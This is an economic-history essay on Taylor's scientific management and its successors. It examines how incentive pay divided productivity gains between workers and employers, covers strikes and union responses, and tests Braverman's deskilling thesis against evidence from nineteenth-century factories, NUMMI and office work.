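A man who made nine forgings instead of the target of ten lost $1.25, more than a third of the day's pay for ten, and earned less than he used to earn for five. If he stayed at his old pace, he lost half his income, so in practice he had to reach ten or find another job.

Taylor wrote that for about nine years, men who understood the work hardly ever missed the target. In the slump of 1893 Midvale lowered wages and, in what Taylor called an error, replaced the differential rate on this job with a flat 25 cents apiece. Output fell to between six and eight a day. Taylor considered this the best possible proof of the differential's value, but the men may have slowed down because a man who turned ten a day now earned $2.50 instead of $3.50.

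*Work, Wages, and Profits* (Gantt, 1919) describes a milder plan that Gantt started at Bethlehem in March 1901. The machine shop had used slide rules and instruction cards since 1899, yet its output over the previous year had barely exceeded the average of the five years before. Gantt thought this was because the men would not help the engineers, who knew a great deal. He offered 50 cents extra to any man who finished all the work on his card that day. Average monthly output rose 76 per cent over the next five months, from 1,173,000 pounds of finished work to 2,069,000. The bonus probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because only about 80 of the 700 men were on it and the shop had also rearranged its machines and speeded them up to suit the new tool steel.

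Gantt later replaced the flat 50 cents with extra time. A worker who finished a three-hour job within three hours received four hours' pay, and one who took longer received his ordinary wage for the time he spent. At 25 cents an hour, the plan works like this:

| Time taken | Pay for the job | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 30 min | $1.00 | 40 cents |
| 3 h | $1.00 | 33 cents |
| 3 h 5 min | 77 cents | 25 cents |
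| 4 h | $1.00 | 25 cents |

Under Gantt's plan, a worker who finished five minutes late lost 23 cents, almost an hour's wages. But he never earned less than his ordinary wage, so a slow worker could support himself while he learned. Taylor recommended the plan for shops that were changing over to the new system and for work that varied from day to day.

The foreman also received a bonus of 10 cents for each of his men who succeeded, or 15 cents each if they all did. With ten men, he got 90 cents if nine succeeded and $1.50 if all ten did. Gantt said this turned the foreman from a driver into a teacher, but the extra 60 cents also gave him a reason to pressure the slowest man.

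Mixter (1915), a professor who proposed a modification of Gantt's plan, compared losing the bonus to falling over a precipice. Some workers who saw that they could not finish in time would slow down as much as they dared. This was rational, since after three hours they earned 25 cents an hour at any speed. Mixter also pointed out that a worker might miss the limit because the time study was wrong or because damp air had slowed the work. He wanted the bonus to shrink gradually over the first 10 to 20 per cent of extra time. In the discussion of his paper, one critic replied that time studies already included an allowance, and that the scheme would be unmanageable in a factory with 150,000 piece prices.

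### Dividing the pig-iron gain

Taylor's story about the pig-iron handlers at Bethlehem made his methods look better than they were, but it includes enough figures to work out how he meant to divide the gain.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tons per man per day | 12.5 | 47.5 | +280% |
| Pay per day | $1.15 | $1.85 | +61% |
| Labour cost per ton | 9.2 cents | 3.9 cents | −58% |

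At the old labour cost per ton, the extra 35 tons a day would have cost the company $3.22. The worker received 70 cents of this, or 22 per cent. The company kept $2.52, out of which it had to pay for the time study and supervision. On the figures the engineers actually recorded for Henry Noll in June 1899 (45.9 tons and $1.72 a day), his share was about 19 per cent.

The Midvale machinists did better by this measure. When a man went from five forgings a day to ten, he got an extra dollar out of a gain of $2.50, or 40 per cent. But Taylor also put the cost of running the lathe at $3.37 a day, which was now spread over twice as many forgings. Including that saving raises the gain to about $5.87 and lowers the machinist's share to 17 per cent.

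Taylor said he had found by trial and error how much extra pay men needed to work at full speed. It was about 30 per cent above the usual wage for routine machine work, 50 to 60 per cent for heavy labour, and 80 to 100 per cent for the most demanding skilled work. If he offered less, most of them went back to their old pace and old pay. These increases were therefore about the least that most men would accept for working faster. Both sides would have been better off with any rise from 70 cents up to $3.22 minus the company's extra costs, and Taylor chose one near the bottom of that range. He thought a larger rise would harm the men, because in his view many who were overpaid worked irregularly and became extravagant and "dissipated".

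In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor admitted that the split seemed "grossly unjust" when stated baldly, but defended it. He argued that the public also had a claim, because consumers ultimately pay both wages and profits, and that in the long run most of the gain would reach them through cheaper iron, as the gains from machinery had. He said the pig-iron handler was easy to replace, was no more tired than a proper day's labour should leave him, and owed his output to a science that other people had developed. Taylor also thought it would be unfair to other labourers who did an honest full day's work if the handler earned 3.6 times as much as they did.

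Taylor was right that consumers tend to gain when competing firms adopt a cheaper method. In this case the benefit was tiny, because the company saved only about 5 cents on a ton of iron that sold for ten dollars or more. The argument also does not settle how the worker and the employer should share the rest of the gain.

Taylor's claims about tiredness and science don't fit the engineers' own records, which show that the target was largely guesswork and that most of the first recruits couldn't keep up. His appeal to fairness between labourers is hard to reconcile with his complaint, in *Shop Management*, that ordinary employers paid every man in a class the same regardless of his efficiency. His remaining argument is that the man was easy to replace. That weak bargaining position explains why the company could pay him so little of the gain, but it doesn't make the split fair.

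Taylor hoped to eliminate bargaining. He wrote that under his system a fair day's work would be a matter for scientific investigation instead of something to be "bargained and haggled over". A stopwatch can help measure how long it takes to load a ton of iron, but no measurement can determine how much of the $3.22 should go to the man who loads it.

Comparing one man's pay before and after also leaves out the people who lost their jobs. At a factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, about 120 young women inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings. After Taylor and his colleagues reorganised the work, 35 women did all of it. They earned $6.50 to $9.00 a week instead of $3.50 to $4.50, and their working day fell from ten and a half hours to eight and a half. They also missed fewer defective balls. But they sat too far apart to talk, and an assistant checked their progress every hour.

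The women who stayed earned more and worked fewer hours. But the weekly wage bill for inspection, estimated from the midpoints of these pay ranges, fell from $480 to about $271. The inspectors as a group lost more than two-fifths of their income. Taylor did not report what happened to those who left.

### The strike at Watertown

Taylor boasted in 1911 that nobody working under the principles of scientific management had gone on strike in thirty years. That August, moulders walked out of the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts where Taylor's associates were introducing the system.

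The army's chief of ordnance, General William Crozier, had brought in Carl Barth to reorganise the arsenal. On 10 August a time-study man, Dwight Merrick, began timing work in the foundry. The moulders met that evening and wrote a petition that called the practice humiliating and "un-American in principle". The next day one of them, Joseph Cooney, lost his job for refusing to let Merrick time him, and the others walked out. They returned about a week later, expecting an official investigation.

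Nelson blames the strikes at Watertown, at the clothing maker Joseph & Feiss and at American Locomotive on managers who could not resist using time study to cut costs quickly. The Watertown moulders, however, struck on the second day of timing, before anybody could have used the results against them, so they were acting on what they expected to happen. As skilled men, they also objected to being timed with a stopwatch as if they were suspects, and a better bonus would not have removed that objection.

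The unions already had reasons to distrust Taylor. Nelson notes in *A Mental Revolution* that many machine-shop owners had introduced time study and incentive pay partly to draw workers away from the International Association of Machinists. By 1910 the American Federation of Labor was also firmly opposed. In *Shop Management*, Taylor had reported with satisfaction that union members left their unions in large numbers once they worked under his system. He called the picked labourers at Bethlehem an ideal labour union, with the employers acting as officers and enforcing the rules.

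The House of Representatives set up a three-member special committee at the unions' urging. Its chairman, William Wilson, had been an official of the miners' union, and another member, William Redfield, was a manufacturer. Taylor testified in January 1912. Drury writes that the committee's report guardedly approved some features of scientific management and condemned others. The committee did not ask for a law against scientific management.

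The unions kept up the pressure, and in 1915 Congress added conditions to its army and navy spending that banned bonuses and stopwatch studies of employees. It kept such restrictions in force until 1949. Government workers were no longer timed, but they also lost the chance to earn extra pay. Private employers could still use both practices.

### Hoxie's inquiry

A federal commission on industrial relations hired Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to find out how scientific management affected workers. Early in 1915 he investigated 35 shops with Robert Valentine, a management consultant, and John Frey, editor of the moulders' union journal. He published the results in his own book, *Scientific Management and Labor*, which was not an official commission report.

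Hoxie found no shop that fully followed the system in Taylor's books. Practices varied widely, and many employers had adopted only the parts that promised quick savings. Setting a standard time was much less objective than its supporters claimed, because it depended heavily on the time-study man's judgement. Hoxie also found that workers had no dependable protection against rate cutting. *Efficiency Methods*, an early textbook that recommended Taylor's works to students, called Hoxie's book "for the most part very searching criticism".

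Taylor died in March 1915, but he had already given his side's usual answer to such findings. In *Principles* he distinguished the "mechanism" of his system, such as time study and bonuses, from its "essence", which was friendly cooperation and a change of attitude among both managers and workers. He said an employer who adopted only the mechanism could expect disaster. At one works with more than 3,000 employees, he wrote, the managers ignored his warning to go slowly. They used time study to drive the men, raised pay very little, and provoked a series of strikes.

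Taylor's distinction between the methods of scientific management and the spirit in which they were applied is reasonable as advice to employers. As a defence of the system it is weak, because Taylor could use it to blame any failure on a lack of the right spirit. It was also of little use to workers, who could not tell when they were timed what their employer would do with the figures two years later.

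### Holding back without a union

Taylor accused union leaders of spreading the belief that high output harmed workers. If unions were the main cause of soldiering, it should have been rare in non-union workplaces. Stanley Mathewson tested this in a 1928 survey, published as *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers*. He found that non-union workers widely held back production to protect their pay or jobs. Nelson reports that Mathewson saw no difference in attitude between workers in smaller, less modern plants and those at General Motors, Westinghouse and other companies famous for advanced management.

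Workers restricted output without a union telling them to, and even the best-known managers had not persuaded them to stop. Mathewson's finding fits the idea that a worker who expects a rate cut is better off hiding how fast he can work, though it does not show that workers restricted output as much as they had in 1880.

In the 1930s, the chemical company Du Pont introduced incentive pay in thirty plants, and many workers found ways to earn more than its engineers had planned. The company eventually responded to the higher wages by curtailing the incentive plans. It thought the standards had been too loose, but the lesson for workers was that unusually high earnings would not last. These events show why that expectation was hard to remove.

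Charles Bedaux's pay system made this suspicion worse. He measured every kind of manual work in a unit named after himself, the B, which combined a fraction of a minute's work with the rest that it required. A worker at normal pace produced 60 Bs an hour. Under his original plan, a worker who did more received only three-quarters of the value of the extra Bs, and foremen and other staff shared the remaining quarter. A woman who earned 60 cents an hour at normal pace and sped up to 80 Bs would produce a third more but earn only a quarter more, or 75 cents. Her foreman would earn money from her speed, and her employer could raise the pace again by reducing the number of Bs allowed for the job.

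By the mid-1930s Bedaux had more than 200 American clients. He was so secretive that historians know little about his work for them, but the records of his British company show that it consistently pressed workers for more output. Nelson contrasts him with Taylor, who opposed wage cuts and speed-up, and concludes that Bedaux made a career of getting workers to do more for less. Strikes and union protests followed in both countries. Bedaux then dropped the B and increased the workers' share of the bonus, so the protests won them some of the money that his engineers had kept from them.

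### The five-dollar day

Ford's workers received an unusually large share of the gain without a union contract. In January 1914 the company announced that it would pay most of them five dollars for an eight-hour day. The lowest rate had been $2.34 for nine hours.

Ford had been struggling to keep workers. According to Henry Ford's memoir, the company had to hire about 53,000 people a year to maintain a workforce of 14,000. In 1915, after the change, it hired 6,508. Much of the drop was due to the new pay, although a recession in 1914 also made workers more careful about leaving a job.

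Henry Ford later called the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made", but the savings from lower turnover were too small to pay for it. The company expected the plan to cost about $10 million in its first year. If the plan avoided roughly 46,500 hirings, the company would have had to save $215 on each to break even. That was 92 days' pay at the old minimum, far more than it would have cost to replace a man whose task often took only minutes to do and not much longer to learn.

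*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), by the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, found that savings on turnover were too small to explain the rise, and that productivity and profits increased while long queues formed for jobs at Ford. An efficiency wage is one that an employer sets above the going rate because he expects better work in return. A man who could earn only half as much elsewhere had good reason to keep up with the line and obey the foreman. In a 1988 paper, Raff put more emphasis on Ford's fear of collective action. A few men could stop an entire assembly line, and radical unionists had been trying to organise Detroit's car workers in 1913.

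Both explanations seem plausible, and the evidence does not clearly favour either. In either case, Ford shared the gain because he needed something from his workers that he could not get at the ordinary wage. Taylor had reasoned the same way at Bethlehem, where he found that paying 60 per cent extra was enough.

The company treated part of the five dollars as a share of profits, and it sent investigators to workers' homes to decide who lived respectably enough to receive that share. The pay also lost value as American consumer prices rose by more than 70 per cent between 1914 and 1919. By 1919, five dollars bought about as much as $2.90 had when Ford made the offer. He raised the daily minimum to six dollars that year, which restored only part of the loss.

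### Bargaining over the stopwatch

Some unions came to accept time study once they had a say in it. Around 1920 the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union and clothing manufacturers in Cleveland agreed to set production standards by time study under joint supervision. In 1941 the union opened its own engineering department, headed by William Gomberg, to check employers' studies and make counter-proposals. Hoxie had treated the judgements in every standard time as a weakness of time study. Gomberg argued that they were proper subjects for bargaining, and the union used them as a reason to take part.

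The United Automobile Workers took a different approach at General Motors. The company kept the right to set production standards, but a worker could challenge one through the grievance procedure, and the union could strike over an unresolved dispute even while the contract was in force. Management therefore had to consider the cost of a stoppage before tightening a standard.

Taylor had no power to prevent rate cutting once he left a firm. At Bethlehem, new owners took over in September 1901, got rid of Gantt and soon stopped paying the foremen's bonus. Many later union contracts restricted rate cutting by allowing the employer to change a standard only if the method, tools or materials changed. Where a union could enforce such a clause, workers had less to fear from showing how fast they could work, so the employer could benefit too.

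Employers could still argue about what counted as a new method, and a worker on a guaranteed rate had a new reason to hide his own improvements. The guarantee also protected workers least when jobs were scarce. Taylor reported that the men displaced at Bethlehem soon found other work, but workers in the 1930s could not count on that. Du Pont, which avoided powerful unions, increased its industrial engineering staff from 28 in 1930 to more than 200 in 1940, at a time when few workers could afford to quit over a tight standard. In the car and tyre industries, workers organised despite high unemployment, and their protests forced companies to cut back or abandon much of their engineers' work.

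## Did breaking work into tasks reduce skill?

A worker who is hard to replace can bargain for a larger share of the gain. Taylor defended the pig-iron handler's small share partly by saying the man was easy to replace. Skilled workers feared that employers who measured and divided up their trades would soon say the same about them. Fifty years before Taylor began, the English mathematician Charles Babbage had explained why an employer might divide up a job even if nobody worked faster as a result.

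### Babbage's pins

Adam Smith wrote that the division of labour made workers more dexterous, saved the time they lost between tasks, and encouraged them to invent better tools. Babbage argued in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that Smith had missed the most important reason the division of labour made goods cheap. An employer who gives a whole job to one person needs someone skilled enough for the hardest part, and has to pay that person's wage for the easy parts too. If the employer splits the job among several people, he can pay skilled wages only for the work that needs skill.

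Suppose a job has H hours of difficult work, for which a skilled worker earns W an hour, and h hours of easy work, which someone else would do for w an hour:

cost with one skilled worker = W × (H + h)

cost with the job divided = W × H + w × h

saving = (W − w) × h

The saving is greatest when skilled labour is expensive and the difficult part is short. Babbage illustrated this with the cost of making a pound of pins, about 5,500 of them, in an English workshop:

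| Process | Who did it | Hours | Labour cost (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Straightening it | Woman and girl | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pointing | Man | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Making the heads | Man and boy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fixing the heads | Woman | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Tinning | Man and woman | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Putting the pins in paper | Woman | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 7.7 | 12.9 |

The man who tinned the pins was the best paid, at about 6 pence an hour. If he had made a whole pound of pins in the same 7.7 hours, the labour would have cost 46 pence, about 3.6 times what it cost when the work was divided. Babbage put the ratio at three and three-quarters, a small error. More than half of the saving comes from fixing the heads, for which the tinner would have earned 24 pence and the woman who did the work earned 5.

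Babbage treated these wages as a measure of skill, which is doubtful. Women and children worked nine-tenths of the hours, and employers could pay them less than men for reasons that had little to do with ability. Fixing the heads on pins evidently took some skill, since a skilful worker could, with great exertion, finish 20,000 a day when the usual number was between 10,000 and 15,000. Yet it paid about a fifth of the tinner's wage. So an employer could save money by dividing a job between men and women even if the two halves were equally difficult.

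Dividing a trade also changes what people learn. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee that watchmaking had 102 branches, each with its own apprentices. Only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in a branch other than his own. The others might be very good at their own work, but few could have made a whole watch.

Babbage thought the division of labour applied equally to mental work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables and realised that he and a few able helpers could not finish them in his lifetime. After reading Smith on pins, he had five or six leading mathematicians choose the formulas and seven or eight competent ones turn these into numbers. Between 60 and 80 others then did the additions and subtractions. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes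 than people who knew more. Dividing the work this way took no craft away from anyone and gave people with little education a part in work that would otherwise not have been done, although Babbage was already designing a machine to replace them.

### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made Babbage's principle the basis of a theory of modern work. Braverman had served a four-year apprenticeship as a coppersmith and spent about fourteen years in the metal trades before he went into publishing. He was a Marxist, and he began with Marx's observation that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. The employer's return depends on what the worker does during that time, so the employer has a strong reason to take control of the work itself.

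Braverman thought Taylor had explained more frankly than anyone else how to do this:

1. Managers gather the knowledge that workers carry in their heads and turn it into rules, tables and formulas. The work then no longer depends on the workers' craft.
2. Managers move the planning into an office, leaving the workers only to carry it out. Braverman called this "the separation of conception from execution".
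3. Managers use their monopoly of this knowledge to lay down each step of the work, how to do it and how long it should take.

The employer can then hire people at lower wages. Taylor wrote in *Shop Management* that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Planning creates new office jobs, but Braverman expected employers to divide those up too, leaving fewer and fewer people in real command of the work. He also thought employers chose machinery partly for the control it gave them. The historian David Noble later applied this argument to numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions.

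The second step is the most important, and Taylor had to defend it before the congressional committee in 1912. He agreed that many workers were clever enough to study their own jobs, but said that they had neither the time nor the money for experiments, and that a workman who found a quicker method would keep it to himself. Elsewhere he pointed out that the pig-iron handlers would hardly have chosen to get rid of seven men in every eight. Braverman replied that Taylor was describing who owned the business and paid for the research, not what the work required. If Braverman was right, an employer could have standard methods without taking the planning away from workers, by paying them to study their jobs and promising that nobody would lose a job as a result.

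Braverman argued that skill had polarised, though people often summarise him as saying that it had declined. He accepted that the average scientific and technical content of work had risen, but thought this was beside the point, because engineers and managers held most of the new knowledge while the majority of workers lost their crafts and got little in return.

### The objections and the replies

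Braverman relied heavily on what Taylor wrote. His clearest example of managerial control was Taylor's story of Schmidt, a worker told when to lift and when to sit. The engineers' records, however, describe a volunteer who happened to last at the job. Few of the firms that Taylor's associates reorganised tried to replace the expertise of skilled workers. Nelson found that machine operators in these firms worked more steadily, did fewer odd jobs away from their machines, and in many cases earned more. Better scheduling also reduced the need for gangs of labourers, so some of the jobs that disappeared were among the least skilled in the factory.

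The sociologist John Bellamy Foster defended Braverman in his introduction to the 1998 edition of the book, arguing that deskilling is a general tendency that comes from constant pressure to lower labour costs and that other forces can modify. This is a fair reading of Braverman, and it means that a few firms that left their craftsmen alone don't refute him. But the case studies Foster cites in Braverman's support, of firms that did reduce skill, can't establish that the tendency usually prevails either, so one has to count jobs to find out.

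Critics also accused Braverman of nostalgia for the craftsman. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had answered the charge in his introduction. He wrote that he had always been "a modernizer" and looked forward to a time when workers would combine a craftsman's mastery of the work with modern science and engineering. In his example of pin-making, a single machine now turns coils of wire into pins already stuck in paper, so nobody needs to spend a lifetime fixing heads onto pins, and the machine's operators could also learn to repair and improve it. His feelings about craft work matter less than the empirical question of whether most people had ever done any.

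The most damaging objection concerns the role of the workers themselves. Paul Sweezy, who wrote the foreword to the original edition, acknowledged that the book left out the subjective side of working-class life. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes how later writers tried to fill this gap. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, in which managers supervise workers closely and leave them little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom and hope to benefit from their initiative. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating the piece-rate quota, which they enjoyed while working hard for the company.

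Foster replied that Braverman had deliberately limited his subject. This explains the omission but does not answer Friedman's argument. If workers resist close control, or know things that managers fail to record, an employer may earn more by leaving them some discretion, so the pursuit of profit would sometimes protect skill. Mathewson's survey of non-union workers in 1928 suggests that such knowledge survived, since workers who successfully hold back output must know something about the job that their managers don't.

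Braverman still has firm supporters. In a 2026 special issue of *New Proposals*, a Marxist journal, the editors want researchers to use his ideas to help workers organise, and object to colleagues who would treat the subject as a neutral science. The issue includes Anna Zoellner and Angus Dixon's study of factual television in Britain, where producer-directors used to both plan and make programmes. Broadcasting companies have since split up the work, and workers compare the result to a sausage factory. Their accounts suggest that employers can separate planning from doing even in creative jobs, though a study of one industry cannot show how common this is.

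### Counting skilled work in hand shops and factories

The best evidence on individual tasks comes from the *Hand and Machine Labor* study, Carroll Wright's comparison of traditional workshops with the most advanced factories of the 1890s. Atack and colleagues found 1,703 occupations in it and matched them to a later census classification, under which manual work is skilled if it requires long training or an apprenticeship, as well as judgement and dexterity. Two members of the team coded the occupations separately and agreed on about 94 per cent of them.

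They then compared 4,398 matching blocks of hand and factory work. On average, the time spent on a block divided up as follows:

| | Hand methods (per cent) | Machine methods (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Skilled manual workers | 43.1 | 12.4 |
| Semi-skilled operatives | 50.5 | 83.3 |
| Labourers | 5.9 | 3.8 |

In 36 per cent of the blocks, less skilled workers did a larger share of the work in the factory than in the hand shop. In most of these blocks, an operative did everything that a craftsman had done before. This strongly supports Braverman's account of what happened to craft work. But the figures for hand methods also support his critics, because operatives and labourers already did more than half of the work in the hand shops.

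If powered machines had been the main cause of deskilling, tasks that factories still did without power should have kept most of their skilled workers. In fact the skilled manual share fell by 24 percentage points in those blocks, compared with 36 points in the blocks that used power. To estimate how much difference power made, Atack and his co-authors used almost the same equation as they had for working time:

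loss of skill = product effect + block effect + λ × M

Loss of skill is 1 if less skilled workers did more of the block in the factory, and 0 otherwise. M is again 1 for a powered block, and the new block effect allows for blocks in which the factory had split or merged tasks. A simple comparison gives a λ of 0.044, which means that power made a loss of skill 4.4 percentage points more likely. Since 55.3 per cent of blocks used power and 35.7 per cent lost skill, power accounts for this share of the deskilling:

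(0.553 × 0.044) ÷ 0.357 = 6.8 per cent

When the economists used their expert's list of activities to correct for owners' choices about which tasks to mechanise, λ rose to 0.101 and the share of deskilling explained by power rose to 15.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 4 to 27 per cent, so the estimate is statistically compatible with the uncorrected one. Even at the top of that range, power would explain little more than a quarter of the deskilling.

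To look for other causes, they replaced the product effects with effects for narrow industries, as they had in their work on productivity, and used a slightly smaller sample:

| | Share of the deskilling (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | 45.6 |
| Larger quantities produced | 17.2 |
| Age of the hand record | 10.8 |
| Steam and water power | 8.0 |
| Difference in quality | 0.5 |
| Shorter working day | −1.6 |
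| Unexplained | 19.5 |

The economists measured the division of labour by the fraction of a product's tasks that the average worker did, which was 49 per cent in the hand shops and 9 per cent in the factories. In their table, the division of labour accounts for nearly six times as much of the deskilling as power does. But they used their expert's list to isolate the causal effect of power only, and they do not claim that the division of labour caused all the deskilling the table attributes to it. Machines also made work easier to divide, so some of that deskilling may be an indirect effect of power.

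The 45.6 per cent should also be treated with caution because the researchers coded the shoemaker who worked alone as skilled in all 72 of his tasks, including the easy ones. When a factory gave an easy task to an operative, this counted as a loss of skill, even though the task had never needed much. The figures therefore measure the worker's skill, not the skill the task required. This way of counting almost automatically produces some of the link between dividing up work and losing skill. Babbage also predicted this link, since his employer saves money by no longer paying craftsmen to do easy work.

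The averages give a task of a few minutes the same weight as one of many hours. When the economists gave longer tasks more weight, the skilled manual share fell less, from 36 to 16 per cent. Wright's staff chose unusually modern factories, so the average factory had probably lost less skill. Since the records date from before Taylor's system spread, stopwatches and instruction cards can't explain the loss.

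The comparison's largest gap is in the kinds of work it covers. It had to leave out tasks that existed only in the factory, such as much of the supervising and inspecting. Wright's staff also recorded production work but not office work, which accounted for many of the new jobs.

### Could jobs lose skill while the workforce gained it?

Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo (2014) used census records to follow the whole manufacturing workforce. Atack and colleagues report that Katz and Margo found the share of skilled manual workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and labourers rose by 7. The share of white-collar workers must have risen by the other 10. Katz and Margo attribute that rise to larger firms, which needed more record-keeping and scheduling. So the manufacturing workforce did polarise by skill, as Braverman believed.

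Katz and Margo found a different pattern in the American economy as a whole. The share of low-skilled jobs fell, the share of middle-skilled jobs stayed about the same, and the share of highly skilled jobs rose.

Average skill can rise even as employers break up a craft. Suppose a factory has 60 craftsmen with four years' training each and 40 labourers with none, so the average is 2.4 years. The owner then divides up the work and employs 20 craftsmen, 60 operatives with six months' training, and 20 engineers and clerks with eight years of extra schooling and training. The average rises to 2.7 years, although two-thirds of the craft jobs have gone.

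Whether workers gain from such a change depends on the job they started in. Taylor argued that his system let an intelligent labourer earn more by doing much of what had been a machinist's work, and let the machinist rise to foreman. The claim about labourers is plausible, because a labourer who became an operative would have learned something new. But only some machinists could have become foremen, because a shop needs fewer foremen than machinists, even with Taylor's eight kinds of foreman.

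After about 1890, electric power began to reduce the demand for unskilled labour. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (1998) found that electrified factories needed fewer people to haul and carry, and that in the early twentieth century the industries with more capital and electricity per worker tended to employ better-educated manual workers. But Rowena Gray (2013) found that electrification also sharply reduced demand for manual jobs that depended on dexterity. Electrification could therefore make schooling more valuable while making a craftsman's manual skill less valuable.

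Wages followed a similar course. Atack, Margo and Rhode find in *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820-1940* that pay within factories became more unequal during the nineteenth century, mainly because of the division of labour. In Massachusetts, wages among production workers then became more equal from the early 1890s to the late 1930s, mostly because the lowest wages caught up, a change they think was mainly due to electrification. Manufacturing therefore did go through a phase of polarisation, but the polarisation did not keep getting worse in the way Braverman's theory would suggest.

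The evidence for his own time is also mixed. Foster cites a study by Erik Olin Wright and Joachim Singelmann which found that jobs that gave workers little control tended to expand in the 1960s, while those with a lot of autonomy declined. But when Wright and Bill Martin extended the analysis to the 1970s in a 1987 paper, they found that managers and experts had become a larger share of the workforce and that the working class had shrunk, the opposite of what Wright, a Marxist, had expected.

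### Workers who timed their own jobs

Braverman assumed that managers who standardised a job would also take the planning away from the worker. A car plant in Fremont, California, tested this assumption. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, which hired most of its first workers from the old plant and recognised the same union, the United Automobile Workers.

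Paul Adler, a professor of management, described the plant in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). Under General Motors, industrial engineers had set the methods and times. At NUMMI, small teams of production workers timed one another with stopwatches and looked for the safest and most efficient way to do each task at a pace they could keep up. They compared results with the team on the other shift and wrote down a standard method that both would follow. Any worker who found a better method could propose it as the new standard.

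By 1986, labour productivity was about twice that of the old plant, and absenteeism had fallen from at least 20 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. The machinery was not especially advanced. Adler concluded that Taylor was right about the value of standard methods but wrong to think that specialists had to impose them.

NUMMI also dealt with Taylor's two reasons for keeping workers out of the study of work. It paid workers for the time they spent on this study, and it promised to avoid lay-offs unless the company was in severe trouble, so a worker who shared an improvement had less reason to fear for his friends' jobs. When sales slumped in the late 1980s, the company kept its surplus workers and put them into training and improvement projects.

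Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two labour writers, gave a much less favourable account in *Choosing Sides* (1988), calling the system "management by stress". Workers could choose how to fit a part, but managers decided how fast the line ran and how many people worked on it. If a team saved a few seconds on each car, managers could give its members more to do or take one of them away. Braverman had already dismissed participation schemes of the 1970s, saying they gave workers the illusion of choice between alternatives that management had fixed. Foster thought that "lean production", the general name for Toyota's methods, had made work worse for most people.

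In 1993 California's safety regulators cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to physical strain when it introduced a new model. Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine studied the episode and found that the company and the union handled the next new model better. The workers' stopwatches had not prevented an unsafe pace, but the workers had a union and a procedure for getting it changed.

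Worker-led time study can't take all the credit for the doubling of productivity, because NUMMI also had new managers, Toyota's production system, and employees who had already seen the plant close. NUMMI is still good evidence that an employer can have detailed standards without keeping knowledge of the job from the workers. They gained some skill in analysing and improving methods, but their ordinary tasks still lasted about a minute each. They could pull a cord to stop the line when something went wrong, but they could not set its normal speed.

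## How far did the methods work in offices?

Taylor moved planning from the workshop to an office. His followers soon asked whether they could also time office workers. Taylor himself came closest to measuring mental work at the factory in Fitchburg, where 35 women eventually inspected as many bicycle balls as 120 had before.

### Inspecting bicycle balls

An inspector laid a row of steel balls in the crease between two fingers of her left hand and rolled them under a strong light. She used a magnet in her right hand to pick out any that were dented, soft, scratched or cracked by fire. An untrained person would have missed most of these faults. A supervisor could see how many balls she inspected but not how carefully, so if the company had paid only for speed, she could have earned more by letting bad balls through.

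Taylor's staff found a way to check quality before they tried to raise output. Each day four trusted inspectors re-examined lots that their colleagues had passed the day before. The foreman changed the lot numbers so that the four did not know whose work they were checking, and the chief inspector checked one of the lots they had re-examined. Every two or three days the foreman also made up a lot with known numbers of perfect balls and of balls with each defect. It looked like any other lot, so he could count exactly how many defects an inspector had missed. When the company later brought in a differential piece rate, pay depended on accuracy as well as quantity.

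Taylor also cut the working day in steps from 10.5 hours to 8.5 for the same daily pay, although the women had voted unanimously against the first cut. He reported that daily output rose each time. Even with no rise in daily output, the shorter day would have increased output per hour by 24 per cent (10.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 1.24) without any time study.

By the end, the inspectors together worked about 298 hours a day, down from 1,260, and each hour of inspection produced 4.2 times as much. If the new system needed ten extra checkers, clerks and teachers (an invented figure), output per person-hour would be 3.3 times as high as before. Taylor said accuracy improved by two-thirds but did not explain how he calculated this, so the inspectors may have missed either two-fifths or two-thirds fewer faults.

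Sanford Thompson, who ran the time study, decided that the job mainly required quick perception followed by quick action. University laboratories measured this quality by timing how long a person took to press a button after seeing a letter. Taylor admitted that many of the women he laid off for lacking it were among the most intelligent, hard-working and trustworthy in the room. He also thought this selection had contributed more to the gain than any other change. As with the pig-iron handlers, not all employers could copy that part of the gain.

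### Timing the typists

William Henry Leffingwell became the best-known promoter of Taylor's methods in offices. His *Scientific office management* (1917) reported on offices that had applied the Taylor system and explained how others could do the same. *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter* (Davies, 1982), a history of American clerical work, describes how Leffingwell and other managers applied these methods.

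In Leffingwell's office, the typists averaged 127 square inches of typing an hour. The managers set a standard of 200 and offered ten cents extra for every hour a typist reached it. They also introduced two twenty-minute breaks a day. The typists all said the standard was too high. The managers then offered one of the slower typists a dollar for the first hour she reached it, and she won it the next day. They made the same offer to the others, who won it one after another until reaching the standard became a habit.

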